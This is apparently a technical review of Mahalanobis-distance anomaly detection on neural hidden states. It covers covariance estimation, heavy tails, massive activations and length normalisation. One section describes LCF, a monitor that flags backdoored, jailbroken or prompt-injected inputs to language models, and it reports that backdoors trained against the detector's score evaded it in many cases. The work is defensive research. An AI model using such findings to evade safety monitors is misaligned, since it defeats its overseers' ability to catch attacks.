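Even with the exact mean and covariance, D² can miss a large shift along a single direction. In this case, the D² of normal inputs follows the chi-square distribution described earlier, which for p = 4,096 has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √8,192 = 90.5. A threshold of 4,310 flags 1% of normal inputs. Suppose an anomaly shifts the vector by ten standard deviations along one direction and leaves the other directions unchanged. This adds 10² = 100 to the average D², which becomes 4,196, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096 + 4 × 100) = 92.7. The threshold is (4,310 − 4,196)/92.7 = 1.23 standard deviations above that average, so the detector catches only about 11% of such anomalies.

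A detector that measured only the affected direction would catch virtually all shifts of ten standard deviations. In the full distance, ordinary variation in the other 4,095 directions dilutes the signal, so a shift has to be nearly 15 standard deviations before the detector catches it half the time. With 768 coordinates, the full-distance detector would catch about 55% of ten-deviation shifts. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results illustrate the opposite effect, where weak signals in hundreds of directions add up to a strong one.

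Dilution also explains part of what Maciejewski and colleagues attribute to estimation error. They shifted outliers by a distance of 8 in 2,000 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each, and found that 5,000 fitting points were too few to tell them from normal points. But this shift raises D² by only 64, about one standard deviation of the normal values. Even with a known covariance, the AUROC would be 0.76, and a similar calculation for 5,000 fitting points gives 0.71. Estimation error mattered far more in another of their simulations, which had 2,000 fitting points for 2,000 coordinates. The AUROC fell to about 0.5, while a score based on the local density of points stayed above 0.8.

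### How LCF computes its score

LCF looks for three kinds of attack: backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains a model to show when the prompt contains a trigger. In one test, a model answered "You are stupid!" whenever a question contained the word "BadMagic". A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model has to process, such as an email.

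The monitor reads the last token of the prompt before the model writes anything. It computes its score in five steps.

1. At each layer l, it takes the difference between successive hidden states, δ_l = h_(l+1) − h_l. This is what the layer added to the residual stream. Min and colleagues expect an attack to cause an unusual jump in it.
2. It subtracts the mean of each coordinate of δ_l over the 200 normal prompts, divides by that coordinate's standard deviation, and takes the length of the result, s_l. This is a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which treats the coordinates as uncorrelated. It requires 4,096 variances per layer instead of 8.4 million covariance entries.
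3. It standardises s_l using its mean and standard deviation over the normal prompts, so that all layers are on the same scale. The 32 layers of Llama-3-8B give a vector z of 32 numbers.
4. It computes an ordinary Mahalanobis distance for z, including the correlations between layers. For this it needs only a 32 × 32 covariance matrix.
5. It flags the prompt if this distance exceeds a threshold meant to give 10% false positives.

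Even the small matrix in step 4 has some sampling error. With 200 examples, the plain sample covariance would inflate the average D² of new inputs by about 20% for 32 layers and 33% for the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B. LCF therefore uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which replaces S with

Σ̂ = (1 − α)S + α(tr S / p)I,

where tr S / p is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and p is here the number of layers. The principal components stay the same, but each variance moves towards the average. If the average is 1 and α is 0.1, a variance of 0 becomes 0.1 and a variance of 10 becomes 9.1, so the matrix always has an inverse.

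Ledoit and Wolf gave a formula for choosing α from the data. The best α is the expected squared error of S divided by the expected squared distance of S from the target (tr S / p)I. It is near 1 when sampling error causes most of the difference between S and the target, and near 0 when the sample is large and the true variances differ. This choice minimises the error of the covariance estimate but does not necessarily give the best detection.

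Min and colleagues left out each of the 200 prompts in turn, refitted the 32 × 32 covariance on the other 199, and scored the prompt they had left out. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of these scores.

### Detection and false alarms

The backdoor tests covered four models, seven ways of poisoning the training data and two harmful behaviours (insults and needless refusals). Each of the 56 combinations had about 200 triggered and 200 clean prompts. The table gives each model's average over its 14 combinations. The last column is for a simpler detector that applies the diagonal distance to only the third-from-last layer.

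| Model | Attacks LCF missed | LCF false positives | Attacks missed using one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 12.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 15.6% | 8.2% |

Min and colleagues report headline figures lower than the full averages for two models, 4.2% for Llama-3 and 1.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. They exclude one combination from each because the backdoored model also misbehaved on clean prompts, which violates the method's assumption that backdoors are dormant on normal inputs. LCF missed about 77% of the attacks on each excluded model. The full averages are more informative because LCF is meant for developers who don't know whether their model has a backdoor and so couldn't make this exclusion.

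Using all layers protects against choosing the wrong one, but it can dilute a signal concentrated in a few layers. On one Llama-3 backdoor, LCF missed 30% of attacks, while the single-layer detector missed 0.5%. On one Qwen2.5-7B backdoor, LCF caught every attack, while the single-layer detector missed 70%. A single-layer detector is also easier to evade. When Min and colleagues trained three backdoors with a moderate penalty on the detector's score, 35% to 98.5% of attacks escaped the single-layer detector, but at most 15.5% escaped LCF. With a stronger penalty, 76.5% of one type of attack escaped LCF too.

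Min and colleagues tested LCF on jailbreaks and prompt injections using versions of the models without backdoors. LCF caught 92% to 100% of prompts that told the model to act as an unrestricted AI, 65.5% to 99% of those with a machine-generated gibberish suffix, and 62% to 100% of those with milder role-play. False positive rates were 13% to 22%. Harmful requests without any jailbreak were harder to detect, with AUROCs from 0.647 on Llama-3 to 0.937 on Qwen2.5-14B. A classifier trained on labelled attacks scored at least 0.981 on the same requests, so LCF's weaker results are due more to how it scores prompts than to a lack of information in the model.

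Prompt injections written as ordinary text caused very large shifts. In one example, a normal email scored 3.5 on Llama-3 against a threshold of 5.15, and the same email with an instruction to answer in cipher scored 19.0. LCF caught all such injections on every model, with 13% to 19% false positives. It did less well when the injection was malicious code in a question about code, catching only 43% on Llama-3. It barely distinguished questions the models would answer incorrectly from those they would answer correctly (AUROC 0.475 to 0.580).

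The excess false positives have a systematic cause, in addition to the random variation that Min and colleagues attribute to having only 200 examples. Random variation should produce rates below 10% about as often as above, but 53 of the 56 backdoor combinations were above. The tests may share calibration prompts, which would make their errors similar, but the leave-one-out procedure also introduces a bias because it refits only the covariance between layers. The means and standard deviations in steps 2 and 3 still come from all 200 prompts, including the one left out, which makes that prompt's score too low. If the coordinates were independent and Gaussian, s_l would average about 0.9 standard deviations higher for a new normal prompt than for a calibration prompt. Correlated coordinates make s_l vary more, so the real bias is probably smaller relative to that variation, but it still increases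 false positives. Repeating every step without the left-out prompt would remove the bias.

The 200 prompts must also resemble those in deployment. Calibrating on general instructions did not work for emails or questions about code, so Min and colleagues calibrated on those separately, with 80 examples each time. They chose layer differences after comparing 16 signals on attacks against Llama-3, so LCF's design depended partly on the attacks it was meant to detect.

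### What each remedy discards

Held-out calibration sets the threshold on normal inputs left out of fitting. It keeps all the information in the vector and only requires setting aside some samples. It corrects the false positive rate, but it can't recover accuracy lost to a noisy covariance estimate. With p = 4,096 and n = 8,192, a held-out threshold of about 8,800 gives 1% false positives, but the detector catches only about 6% of the ten-deviation shifts, compared with 11% if the covariance were known.

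Shrinkage and diagonal covariance change the ranking. Talur and colleagues compared the AUROC of each with that of the uncorrected covariance on RoBERTa. They used α = 0.1 for shrinkage, and choosing α by Ledoit and Wolf's method gave almost identical results.

| Dataset | Samples | Uncorrected | Diagonal | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 |
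| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| CLINC150, 5 requests per intent | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| CLINC150, 10 requests per intent | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 |

Both remedies help a lot with a few dozen samples but hardly at all with 1,500. Even 1,500 samples are only two per coordinate, so new inputs would get inflated distances, but AUROC doesn't reveal this because the inflation affects normal and anomalous inputs alike. With 60 samples, shrinkage recovers about two thirds of the gap between the uncorrected score and the 0.989 that Talur and colleagues got with a covariance estimated from 30,000 requests. Closing the rest of the gap requires information about the covariance that 60 samples don't provide.

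A diagonal covariance discards all correlations. Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The point (1, −1) breaks this pattern, and its full Mahalanobis distance is 14. Its diagonal distance is only 1.4, the same as for the point (1, 1), which fits the pattern.

Shrinkage weakens the correlations without removing them, and it makes small variances nearly equal. If the average variance is 1 and α is 0.1, directions with variances of 0.001 and 0.01 both become about 0.1, so their weights fall from 1,000 and 100 to about 10. Standardising the coordinates first keeps a few high-variance coordinates from dominating the average. *CLASP* (2026), a detector for models that process images and text, does this before applying Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

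Projection computes the distance using only the first k principal components. *ReMaD* (2026) does this because inverting the covariance magnifies noise in low-variance directions. Projection also reduces dilution if the anomaly shows up in the components it keeps. But Kamoi and Kobayashi found most of their signal outside the first 9 components, and Podolskiy and colleagues found theirs after the 150th. On such data, projection would discard the most useful directions.

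Mahalanobis distance can also weaken a signal that lies in high-variance directions, because it divides by the variance. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, points out that shrinkage only partly repairs this. Shrinkage with α = 1 gives plain Euclidean distance, which avoids the division. In Maciejewski and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, Euclidean distance beat the diagonal, shared and per-class versions of Mahalanobis distance in three of six comparisons. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, its AUROC was 0.874, against 0.782 for the shared covariance. With CIFAR-100 as normal and house numbers as anomalies, Euclidean distance did worst, at 0.752, and the diagonal version did best, at 0.859.

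When a classifier has many classes, sharing information about their covariances can also reduce the number of samples needed. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) gave each class its own covariance but pulled it towards the average over all classes, by an amount they estimated from the data. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes, this raised AUROC on anomalies that resembled the normal images from 0.898 with a single shared covariance to 0.906. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 768 coordinates, AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.707, probably because the model had to estimate about 295 million covariance entries. A version with a separate diagonal covariance for each class needed only 768,000 variances and reached 0.806.

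However, Linderman and colleagues first rotated the vectors so that the coordinates were uncorrelated within classes on average. Their diagonal covariance therefore discards less information than LCF's, which uses the model's original coordinates. To find the rotation, they needed a full covariance matrix pooled over all the training images, and 200 prompts would have been too few to estimate one.

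## Heavy tails and the Gaussian threshold

If hidden states are Gaussian, with 4,096 coordinates and a known covariance, their squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-square distribution and should exceed 4,310 for 1% of non-anomalous inputs. Some detectors outside language modelling take their threshold from this distribution. For example, *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), a method for monitoring data streams, counts a point as unexplained if its squared distance exceeds the 99% quantile. Whether such a threshold is safe for language models depends on how their hidden states are distributed, and published measurements of that distribution seem to conflict.

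### What researchers have measured

Two studies found roughly Gaussian hidden states. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) examined how hidden-state values are distributed because they wanted to speed up models by skipping values close to zero. They ran Llama-3-8B on web text and drew histograms at blocks 8, 16 and 24. The states entering the attention and MLP blocks looked Gaussian, while the states inside those blocks looked Laplacian, with a sharper peak and heavier tails. Liu and colleagues judged the shapes by eye, using one histogram for each state rather than one for each coordinate, and noted that some activations contain outliers.

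*Expected Attention* (Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou, 2025) compressed the memory that a model keeps of earlier tokens, using a Gaussian to predict which of those tokens the model will need later. The paper shows similar histograms for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, covering the hidden states before the MLP and the queries, which are vectors that attention computes from hidden states to search earlier tokens. Both looked approximately Gaussian, apart from a few extreme values in the hidden states. The paper did not formally test the shape, but attention scores predicted from the Gaussian correlated strongly with the real ones. This supports the Gaussian as an approximation for typical tokens, but a detector's threshold depends on the most extreme 1%, where a histogram shows little detail.

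Liu and colleagues may also have plotted histograms of a state that is easier to model. They suggest that normalisation could explain why the values are centred on zero, so they probably recorded the normalised copies that the blocks read. Normalisation gives all vectors nearly the same length, so histograms made after it can't show how much lengths vary in the residual stream.

Evidence of heavier tails comes from research on number formats. *Learning from Students* (2024) compared the Gaussian with Student's t, a bell curve whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom fall. Student's t fitted the activations of three older models better, with average degrees of freedom of 5.9 for OPT-1B, 6.8 for BLOOM-560M and 4.5 for BLOOM-7B. However, a number format has to cover many coordinates at once, and mixing coordinates with different variances can produce a heavy tail even if each is Gaussian.

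The most extreme values are in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, examined hidden states after each layer had added its output. They call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude or more. In one hidden state of Llama-2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median magnitude was 0.2. The model's massive values always appeared in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They arose abruptly in layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30.

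*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in layer outputs, using a similar criterion of 1,000 times the mean magnitude. It also reports outliers in the inputs to the MLP's last matrix, but only in a few early and late layers. In the layer outputs, values of opposite sign gradually cancel the outliers over the final layers, so a detector applied to a middle layer is exposed to more outliers than one applied to the last layer.

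Newer models also have massive activations. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, report average values of about −300 in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B and −9,057 in Qwen2.5-7B, both at the first token. *WaterSIC* (2026) remarks that the "outlier features" of early language models have largely disappeared with newer training methods, but that term usually means coordinates that are large at many tokens, not massive activations. Sun and colleagues found 10 such coordinates in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, and none of them held massive activations.

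The two sets of findings are compatible, because massive activations often number fewer than ten among tens of millions of values and so would be invisible in a histogram of the whole state. But neither set directly shows how whole vectors vary from one normal input to another, which is what matters for Mahalanobis distance.

### Kurtosis of a token and kurtosis of a coordinate

Kurtosis is a common measure of how heavy a tail is. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and equals 3 for a Gaussian. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), Kaul, Ma and colleagues measured it in hidden states after the residual addition, using models they had trained. In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged 1,657 for the first token and 352 for later tokens.

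Kaul and colleagues computed these kurtosis values across the coordinates of a single token, so a high value means that a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. The values don't test a Gaussian detector's assumption, which is about how each coordinate varies across inputs.

Their own simplified model of a hidden state shows the difference. They write it as

x = αe_i + z,

where e_i is 1 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere, α is a large number and z is a vector of independent standard normal values. If α equals the number of coordinates p, the kurtosis across coordinates is about p − 4, or 4,092 for 4,096 coordinates. But if α is the same for every input, x is exactly Gaussian, with a mean of α in coordinate i and an identity covariance. Mahalanobis distance subtracts that mean, and D² follows the chi-square distribution perfectly.

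The opposite can happen when each vector of independent standard normal values is multiplied by its own random factor. The kurtosis across the coordinates of any one vector is still about 3, because the factor cancels. But the kurtosis of one coordinate across inputs rises above 3, so the Gaussian assumption fails.

Kaul and colleagues point out that a suitable rotation spreads the large coordinate evenly over all the others and brings the kurtosis across coordinates down to 3. This rotation leaves the full Mahalanobis distance unchanged, because the mean and covariance rotate with the data. A diagonal distance, such as the one in Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, depends on the choice of axes.

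Massive activations are nearly harmless when every token a detector scores has them, because they are nearly constant and the detector removes constants when it subtracts the mean. Over 100 text sequences, the largest activation in Llama-2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. In Llama-2-13B, the mean was −1,278 and the standard deviation was 15. Sun and colleagues could replace these values with their means without harming the models, whereas setting them to zero ruined both. Massive activations cause problems when only some of the scored vectors have them.

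### Why the chi-square threshold fails

Even if every coordinate were Gaussian across inputs, the whole vector might not be. Suppose x₁ is standard normal, and x₂ is either x₁ or −x₁, depending on a coin toss. Both coordinates are Gaussian, and their correlation is zero. But all the points lie on two diagonal lines, whereas a joint Gaussian would form a round cloud. The point (2, 0) can never occur, yet its Mahalanobis distance is only 2, and 16% of the points that do occur score higher.

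In thousands of dimensions, the most damaging departure may be a factor that all the coordinates of a vector share. A simple model is

x = μ + √W · g,

where g is a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance Σ, and W is an independent random scale with mean 1. The covariance of x is still Σ. The squared distance is

D² = W · gᵀΣ⁻¹g = W · Q,

where Q follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom. For p = 4,096, Q has a standard deviation of only 2.2% of its mean, so D² is approximately 4,096 W. The threshold of 4,310 is just 5.2% above 4,096. The detector therefore flags most inputs whose W exceeds 1.05, or whose deviation from the mean is more than about 2.6% larger than √W = 1 would give.

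The multivariate t distribution is a standard example of this model. With ν degrees of freedom, its scale is W = (ν − 2)/V, where V follows a chi-square distribution with ν degrees of freedom. For ν = 5 the scale is 3/V, which has mean 1 because the mean of 1/V is 1/3. The false positive rate is then

P(D² > 4,310) = P(3Q/V > 4,310) = P(V < 3Q/4,310).

Replacing Q with its mean of 4,096 changes this very little and gives

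P(V < 2.85) ≈ 0.28.

A threshold meant to flag 1% of normal inputs flags 28% of them. *Learning from Students* reports a range that includes five degrees of freedom, although its fits do not show that hidden states follow a multivariate t distribution. The same calculation gives the following false positive rates for other dimensions and tails.

| Coordinates | ν = 5 (kurtosis 9) | ν = 100 (kurtosis 3.06) | ν = 1,000 (kurtosis 3.006) |
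|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 16% | 4% | 1.2% |
| 768 | 25% | 20% | 4% |
| 4,096 | 28% | 33% | 15% |

The table gives the kurtosis of a single coordinate across inputs. Even the heaviest of these tails only doubles the false positive rate when there is one coordinate. With 4,096 coordinates, a distribution whose coordinates each have a kurtosis of 3.006 gives 15 times the intended rate, although that kurtosis is too close to the Gaussian value of 3 for a histogram of one coordinate to reveal the difference.

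The rate at 4,096 coordinates is higher for ν = 100 than for ν = 5, although the tail is lighter. With ν = 5, a few vectors have a very large scale, so most of the others are below the average, and the median D² is about 2,800. With ν = 100, the scales are closer to 1, and more vectors fall just above the threshold. The excess rate at the 1% threshold therefore comes mainly from ordinary variation in scale and less from rare extreme values.

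The scale of real hidden states very likely varies by more than a few percent. Gupta and colleagues found that vector lengths vary widely within a layer before normalisation. Length differs from W because it includes the mean and depends mostly on high-variance directions, but it seems unlikely that the scale stays almost constant in all the other directions.

### Direct tests of the joint distribution

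A shared scale shows much more clearly in the distribution of D² than in single coordinates, where each coordinate's own variation hides the effect of W. With 10,000 inputs, the sampling error in a Gaussian coordinate's kurtosis is about 0.05, so the excess kurtosis of 0.006 for ν = 1,000 would be undetectable. D² sums over 4,096 directions, and most of their independent variation cancels. For ν = 1,000, D² has a standard deviation of 205, compared with 91 for a Gaussian.

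*Semantic Volume* (2025) applies this kind of test to embeddings, vectors that represent whole pieces of text. The study reduced their dimensions with PCA, then compared their squared Mahalanobis distances with the chi-square distribution. On its measure of agreement, 90.5% of question embeddings and 71.4% of answer embeddings passed the paper's own cutoff of 0.8. The paper describes the fit as imperfect. It uses the Gaussian to interpret a measure of uncertainty, which requires less precision than setting a 1% threshold.

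*QAEncoder* (2024) also used a quantile plot to compare D² for text embeddings with the chi-square distribution. It tried the Henze–Zirkler test, which checks whether data are jointly Gaussian, on artificial Gaussian data with 768 dimensions. The test tended to wrongly reject these data unless there were many samples per dimension, so the study instead tested each coordinate separately with the Anderson–Darling test, which can't detect non-Gaussian structure in how the coordinates vary together.

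Research on images and video has made the same compromise. *Igeood* (2022) tested each coordinate of an image classifier's hidden states separately because a joint test would be weak in high dimensions. Most layers looked Gaussian, but the second-to-last one sometimes did not. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) projected image vectors onto 1,000 random directions and tested each projection, and vectors from the Inception network failed. Random projections can reveal joint structure that the original coordinates don't show, but each projection still gives only one number per input, so it is no more sensitive than a single coordinate to a small variation in scale.

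*Beyond FVD* (2024) tested whether vectors from a video model were jointly Gaussian, using the Henze–Zirkler test and Mardia's tests for skewness and kurtosis. Mardia's kurtosis is the average of D⁴, which should equal p(p + 2) for Gaussian data in p dimensions. It is three times as large for a multivariate t with five degrees of freedom. All three tests rejected the Gaussian on every video dataset and did not reject it for artificial Gaussian data with 100 dimensions.

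None of these studies tests the joint distribution of hidden states in the residual stream of a language model. The evidence for Llama and Qwen consists of histograms and lists of outliers. A developer who already has a detector could test this by computing D² on held-out normal inputs and comparing the results with a chi-square distribution. The comparison must allow for errors in the estimated covariance, which also raise D² for new inputs. Keeping that effect small would require far more than ten samples per coordinate.

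### Extreme points in the fitting set

Heavy tails affect the scores as well as the threshold, because extreme points distort the covariance used to compute the scores. For independent samples, the standard error of a coordinate's estimated variance is proportional to √((κ − 1)/n), where κ is the coordinate's kurtosis across inputs and n is the number of samples. This error is twice as large for a kurtosis of 9 as for a Gaussian (κ = 3), so matching the Gaussian's accuracy takes four times as many samples. With a kurtosis of 9, 15,000 requests would therefore give about the same accuracy as 3,750 Gaussian ones.

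Massive activations can do more damage. Suppose a detector for Llama-2-7B fits one Gaussian to all tokens of many 100-token texts. To keep the calculation simple, let coordinate 1415 be 2,557 at the first token of each text and close to zero at the other 99, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A share q = 0.01 of the vectors then has the massive value M = 2,557, and the variance of the coordinate is about

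q(1 − q)M² ≈ 64,700,

which gives a standard deviation of 254. If an anomaly shifts an ordinary token by 10 in this coordinate, that is 20 times the usual variation there. The detector counts it as 0.04 standard deviations and misses it.

The first tokens hardly stand out either. Their squared distance along this coordinate is (1 − q)²M² / (q(1 − q)M²) = (1 − q)/q = 99. Because M cancels, a massive activation of a million would also add 99 to D². The extreme points inflate the variance so much that they no longer look extreme, which statisticians call masking. A shift of ten standard deviations has a similar effect on D², and a full-distance detector with 4,096 coordinates detects such a shift only about 11% of the time.

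Averaging over tokens produces a different distortion, in which the averaged vector partly reflects the length of the prompt. A massive value of 2,557 at one token contributes 128 to the average of a 20-token prompt and 13 to that of a 200-token prompt. An unusually short prompt can therefore look anomalous because of its length alone.

### When the ranking survives

Suppose the covariance is accurate and only the shape is not Gaussian. Mahalanobis distance may still rank inputs correctly, from most to least probable. The condition is that the distribution is elliptical, meaning that its density depends on x only through D(x), and that the density falls as D rises. The multivariate t satisfies it, since its density is proportional to

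(1 + D²/(ν − 2))^(−(ν + p)/2).

This decreases as D grows, for any number of degrees of freedom, so heavy tails alone do not put inputs in the wrong order.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) assumes that normal vectors are Gaussian within each class and that anomalies are spread uniformly over the relevant region. Under these assumptions, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that a threshold on the density of normal inputs catches as many of these anomalies as any test can at a given false positive rate. With a single class, thresholding Mahalanobis distance is such a test, and the argument carries over to elliptical distributions with heavy tails. With several classes, the result holds only approximately, because the density sums contributions from every class, while Mahalanobis distance uses only the nearest.

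But real anomalies need not be uniform, and a correct ranking by density can still separate them badly. For example, an anomaly that shifts a vector by 20 standard deviations along one direction adds 400 to D² on average. If normal inputs are Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates, the detector catches 97% of these anomalies at a 1% false positive rate, and the AUROC is 0.999. If normal inputs follow a multivariate t with five degrees of freedom, their scale varies so much that the standard deviation of D² is about 5,800, far more than the 400 added by the anomaly. Recall falls to 1%, the same as the false positive rate, and the AUROC falls to about 0.57. Dividing each vector by its length before fitting is one way to reduce the variation in scale.

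When the distribution is not elliptical, Mahalanobis distance can rank inputs in the wrong order. For example, a coordinate that follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 is skewed and never negative. The value −1 is therefore impossible but has a distance of 2, while the value 4 has a distance of 3, although 1.8% of normal inputs are at least that large. Any threshold that flags −1 also flags about 5% or more of normal inputs.

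Curved structure causes similar errors. If normal points are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is at the centre. Every normal point then has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.4, while an anomaly at the centre has a distance of zero and is ranked as the most normal point. The same error occurs in the gaps between separate clusters. Changing the threshold cannot correct these errors, because the anomalies score lower than the normal inputs.

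Histograms of individual coordinates reveal little about whether the data form curves or clusters. In the coin-toss example, both coordinates are exactly Gaussian, yet the detector gives an impossible point a lower anomaly score than many normal ones. The near-Gaussian histograms from Llama-3-8B are therefore weak evidence that D ranks inputs well. Tests on actual anomalies, like those on intent classifiers, are better evidence.

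### Empirical thresholds

The simplest fix is to ignore the chi-square distribution and set the threshold from the scores of normal inputs. The monitors for language models described so far do this. *TrajGuard* (2026), which looks for jailbreaks in a model's hidden states as it generates text, also uses an empirical quantile, but to help choose which layers to read. After PCA, it fits one Gaussian to harmless examples and another to malicious ones, using a shrunken covariance, and draws a boundary at the distance that contains 90% of the malicious examples.

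As with errors in the covariance, setting the threshold on held-out normal inputs corrects the false positive rate but doesn't recover lost recall. For the multivariate t with five degrees of freedom, the D² threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate is about 22,200, five times the Gaussian one, and the detector misses any anomaly that scores below it.

Heavy tails also push a cautious threshold further above the level needed. By Gao's formula, a developer who wants 95% confidence in a false positive rate of at most 1% can set the threshold at the highest score among 299 normal inputs. For Gaussian data with 4,096 coordinates, that score is typically around 4,350, barely above the exact threshold of 4,310. For the multivariate t, it is typically around 36,000, well above the exact threshold of 22,200. More calibration data would narrow this gap.

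### Robust covariance estimates

A second repair limits the influence of extreme points on the covariance. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) reviews the best-known method, the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). MCD searches for the h samples, out of n, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the most compact group of that size. It computes the mean and covariance from this group alone, so a limited number of outliers can't inflate them.

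If h is not larger than the number of coordinates, the determinant is zero for every group of h samples, so the criterion can't choose between groups. For 4,096 coordinates, the compact group alone must contain more than 4,096 samples. Hubert and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by regularising the matrix, much as shrinkage does. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022), which looks for texts with words swapped to fool a classifier, reduces the number of dimensions with a non-linear form of PCA before applying the MCD.

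Massive activations make only a few coordinates of a vector extreme, and the rest may be usable. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) builds a Mahalanobis detector with two forms of the MCD. The casewise form discards whole samples, while the cellwise form is designed for corruption of individual entries. The cellwise form seems to suit massive activations better, but these are a normal part of how the model works. A detector that treats them as corruption in the fitting set should therefore treat them the same way in new inputs, or it will raise a false alarm at every first token.

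A robust estimate doesn't fix the chi-square threshold and can make it flag even more normal inputs. Suppose the MCD uses the most compact half of a very large sample from the multivariate t with five degrees of freedom and 4,096 coordinates. That half contains the vectors with the smallest scales, and its covariance is about 0.45 Σ, so every squared distance more than doubles. Even with the usual correction, which assumes Gaussian data, the threshold of 4,310 flags about 70% of normal inputs instead of 28%. The ranking is the same as with Σ, since every distance grows by the same factor. For this distribution, the robust estimate is useful only if it captures the shape of the covariance more accurately from a limited sample, and it still needs an empirical threshold.

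The MCD also can't distinguish contamination from legitimate but rare inputs. If 5% of normal conversations are in Swahili, they may all fall outside the compact group. The detector would then treat Swahili as anomalous, even though the developer included it in the fitting set. Feng and colleagues reduced this kind of false alarm by adding only 20 Swahili conversations, a minority that a robust estimator might have discarded.

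### Leaving out the first token

Dropping the first token is easy and removes the largest outliers in many models. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Llama-2-13B only at the first token, and the largest ones that Raman and colleagues list for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are also there. Dropping it is a sensible default for detectors that average over tokens or score each one separately. A detector that reads only the last token of a prompt already excludes the first token.

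In other models, excluding the first token removes only some of the massive activations. Llama-2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break, and Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B have them at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" or "of". Excluding the first token also does not remove coordinates that are large at most tokens. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model of Kaul and colleagues, kurtosis across coordinates was still 352 without the first token.

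In Llama-2-7B, the first full stop in a prompt has a massive activation, which can affect even a detector that uses only the last token. That full stop may be the last token of a one-sentence prompt, but in a two-sentence prompt it comes earlier, and the last token has no massive activation. Normal prompts that differ only in their number of sentences would then form two groups thousands of units apart in coordinate 1415. A chat format that ends every prompt with the same marker would prevent this, as long as the marker behaves consistently. A developer can check for this by listing the largest coordinates at the scored token for a few hundred normal prompts.

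## Normalising length and subtracting a background distance

Two repairs change the anomaly score, because a better threshold can't recover an anomaly hidden by random variation in scale. One divides every vector by its length before fitting the detector. The other subtracts a second Mahalanobis distance, measured to a broader set of inputs. The evidence for dividing by length comes from image classifiers, while researchers have tried background subtraction on both images and text.

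### Uneven results across image models

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) investigated why Mahalanobis distance works well on some image classifiers and badly on others that are just as accurate. The classifiers sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the detector uses one mean per class and a shared covariance. Müller and Hein first tested the detector on NINCO, a set of photographs that belong to none of those classes. With a threshold that passes 95% of normal photographs, it missed 31.3% of the anomalies on one vision transformer (ViT) with 84.5% classification accuracy, and 58.2% on SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy.

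Müller and Hein sampled vectors from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B, and the lengths of these samples stayed close to their average. The lengths of the real vectors varied far more, both between classes and within them, and had heavy tails. In the ViT, the real lengths were distributed roughly as expected under the fitted Gaussians. The shared covariance also fitted SwinV2-B worse. In a random direction, the variance of a single class typically differed from the shared variance by about 51%, compared with 22% for the ViT.

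On SwinV2-B, photographs with longer vectors got larger distances, whether or not they were anomalies. Müller and Hein then multiplied only the anomalies' vectors by a constant. The detector caught every anomaly when they doubled the vectors and missed every one when they halved them or set them to zero. A vector of zeros passed as normal because its squared distance to the nearest class mean, μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c, was below the threshold.

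Mahalanobis++ replaces each vector x with x/‖x‖ in both fitting and scoring. On SwinV2-B, this cut the share of NINCO anomalies missed from 58.2% to 31.3%, and the typical mismatch between class and shared variances fell from 51% to 35%. Across 44 models and five anomaly sets, the average share missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the models improved. Two of the three exceptions were the ViT described above and a larger one trained by the same recipe, whose vector lengths already varied little. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on the normalised distance and finds further information in the distances to the other classes, which the usual score ignores.

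### What the division removes

The random-scale model of heavy tails, x = μ + √W · g, shows why dividing by length can work. If the mean μ is zero, then

x/‖x‖ = √W · g / (√W · ‖g‖) = g/‖g‖,

and the random scale W has disappeared.

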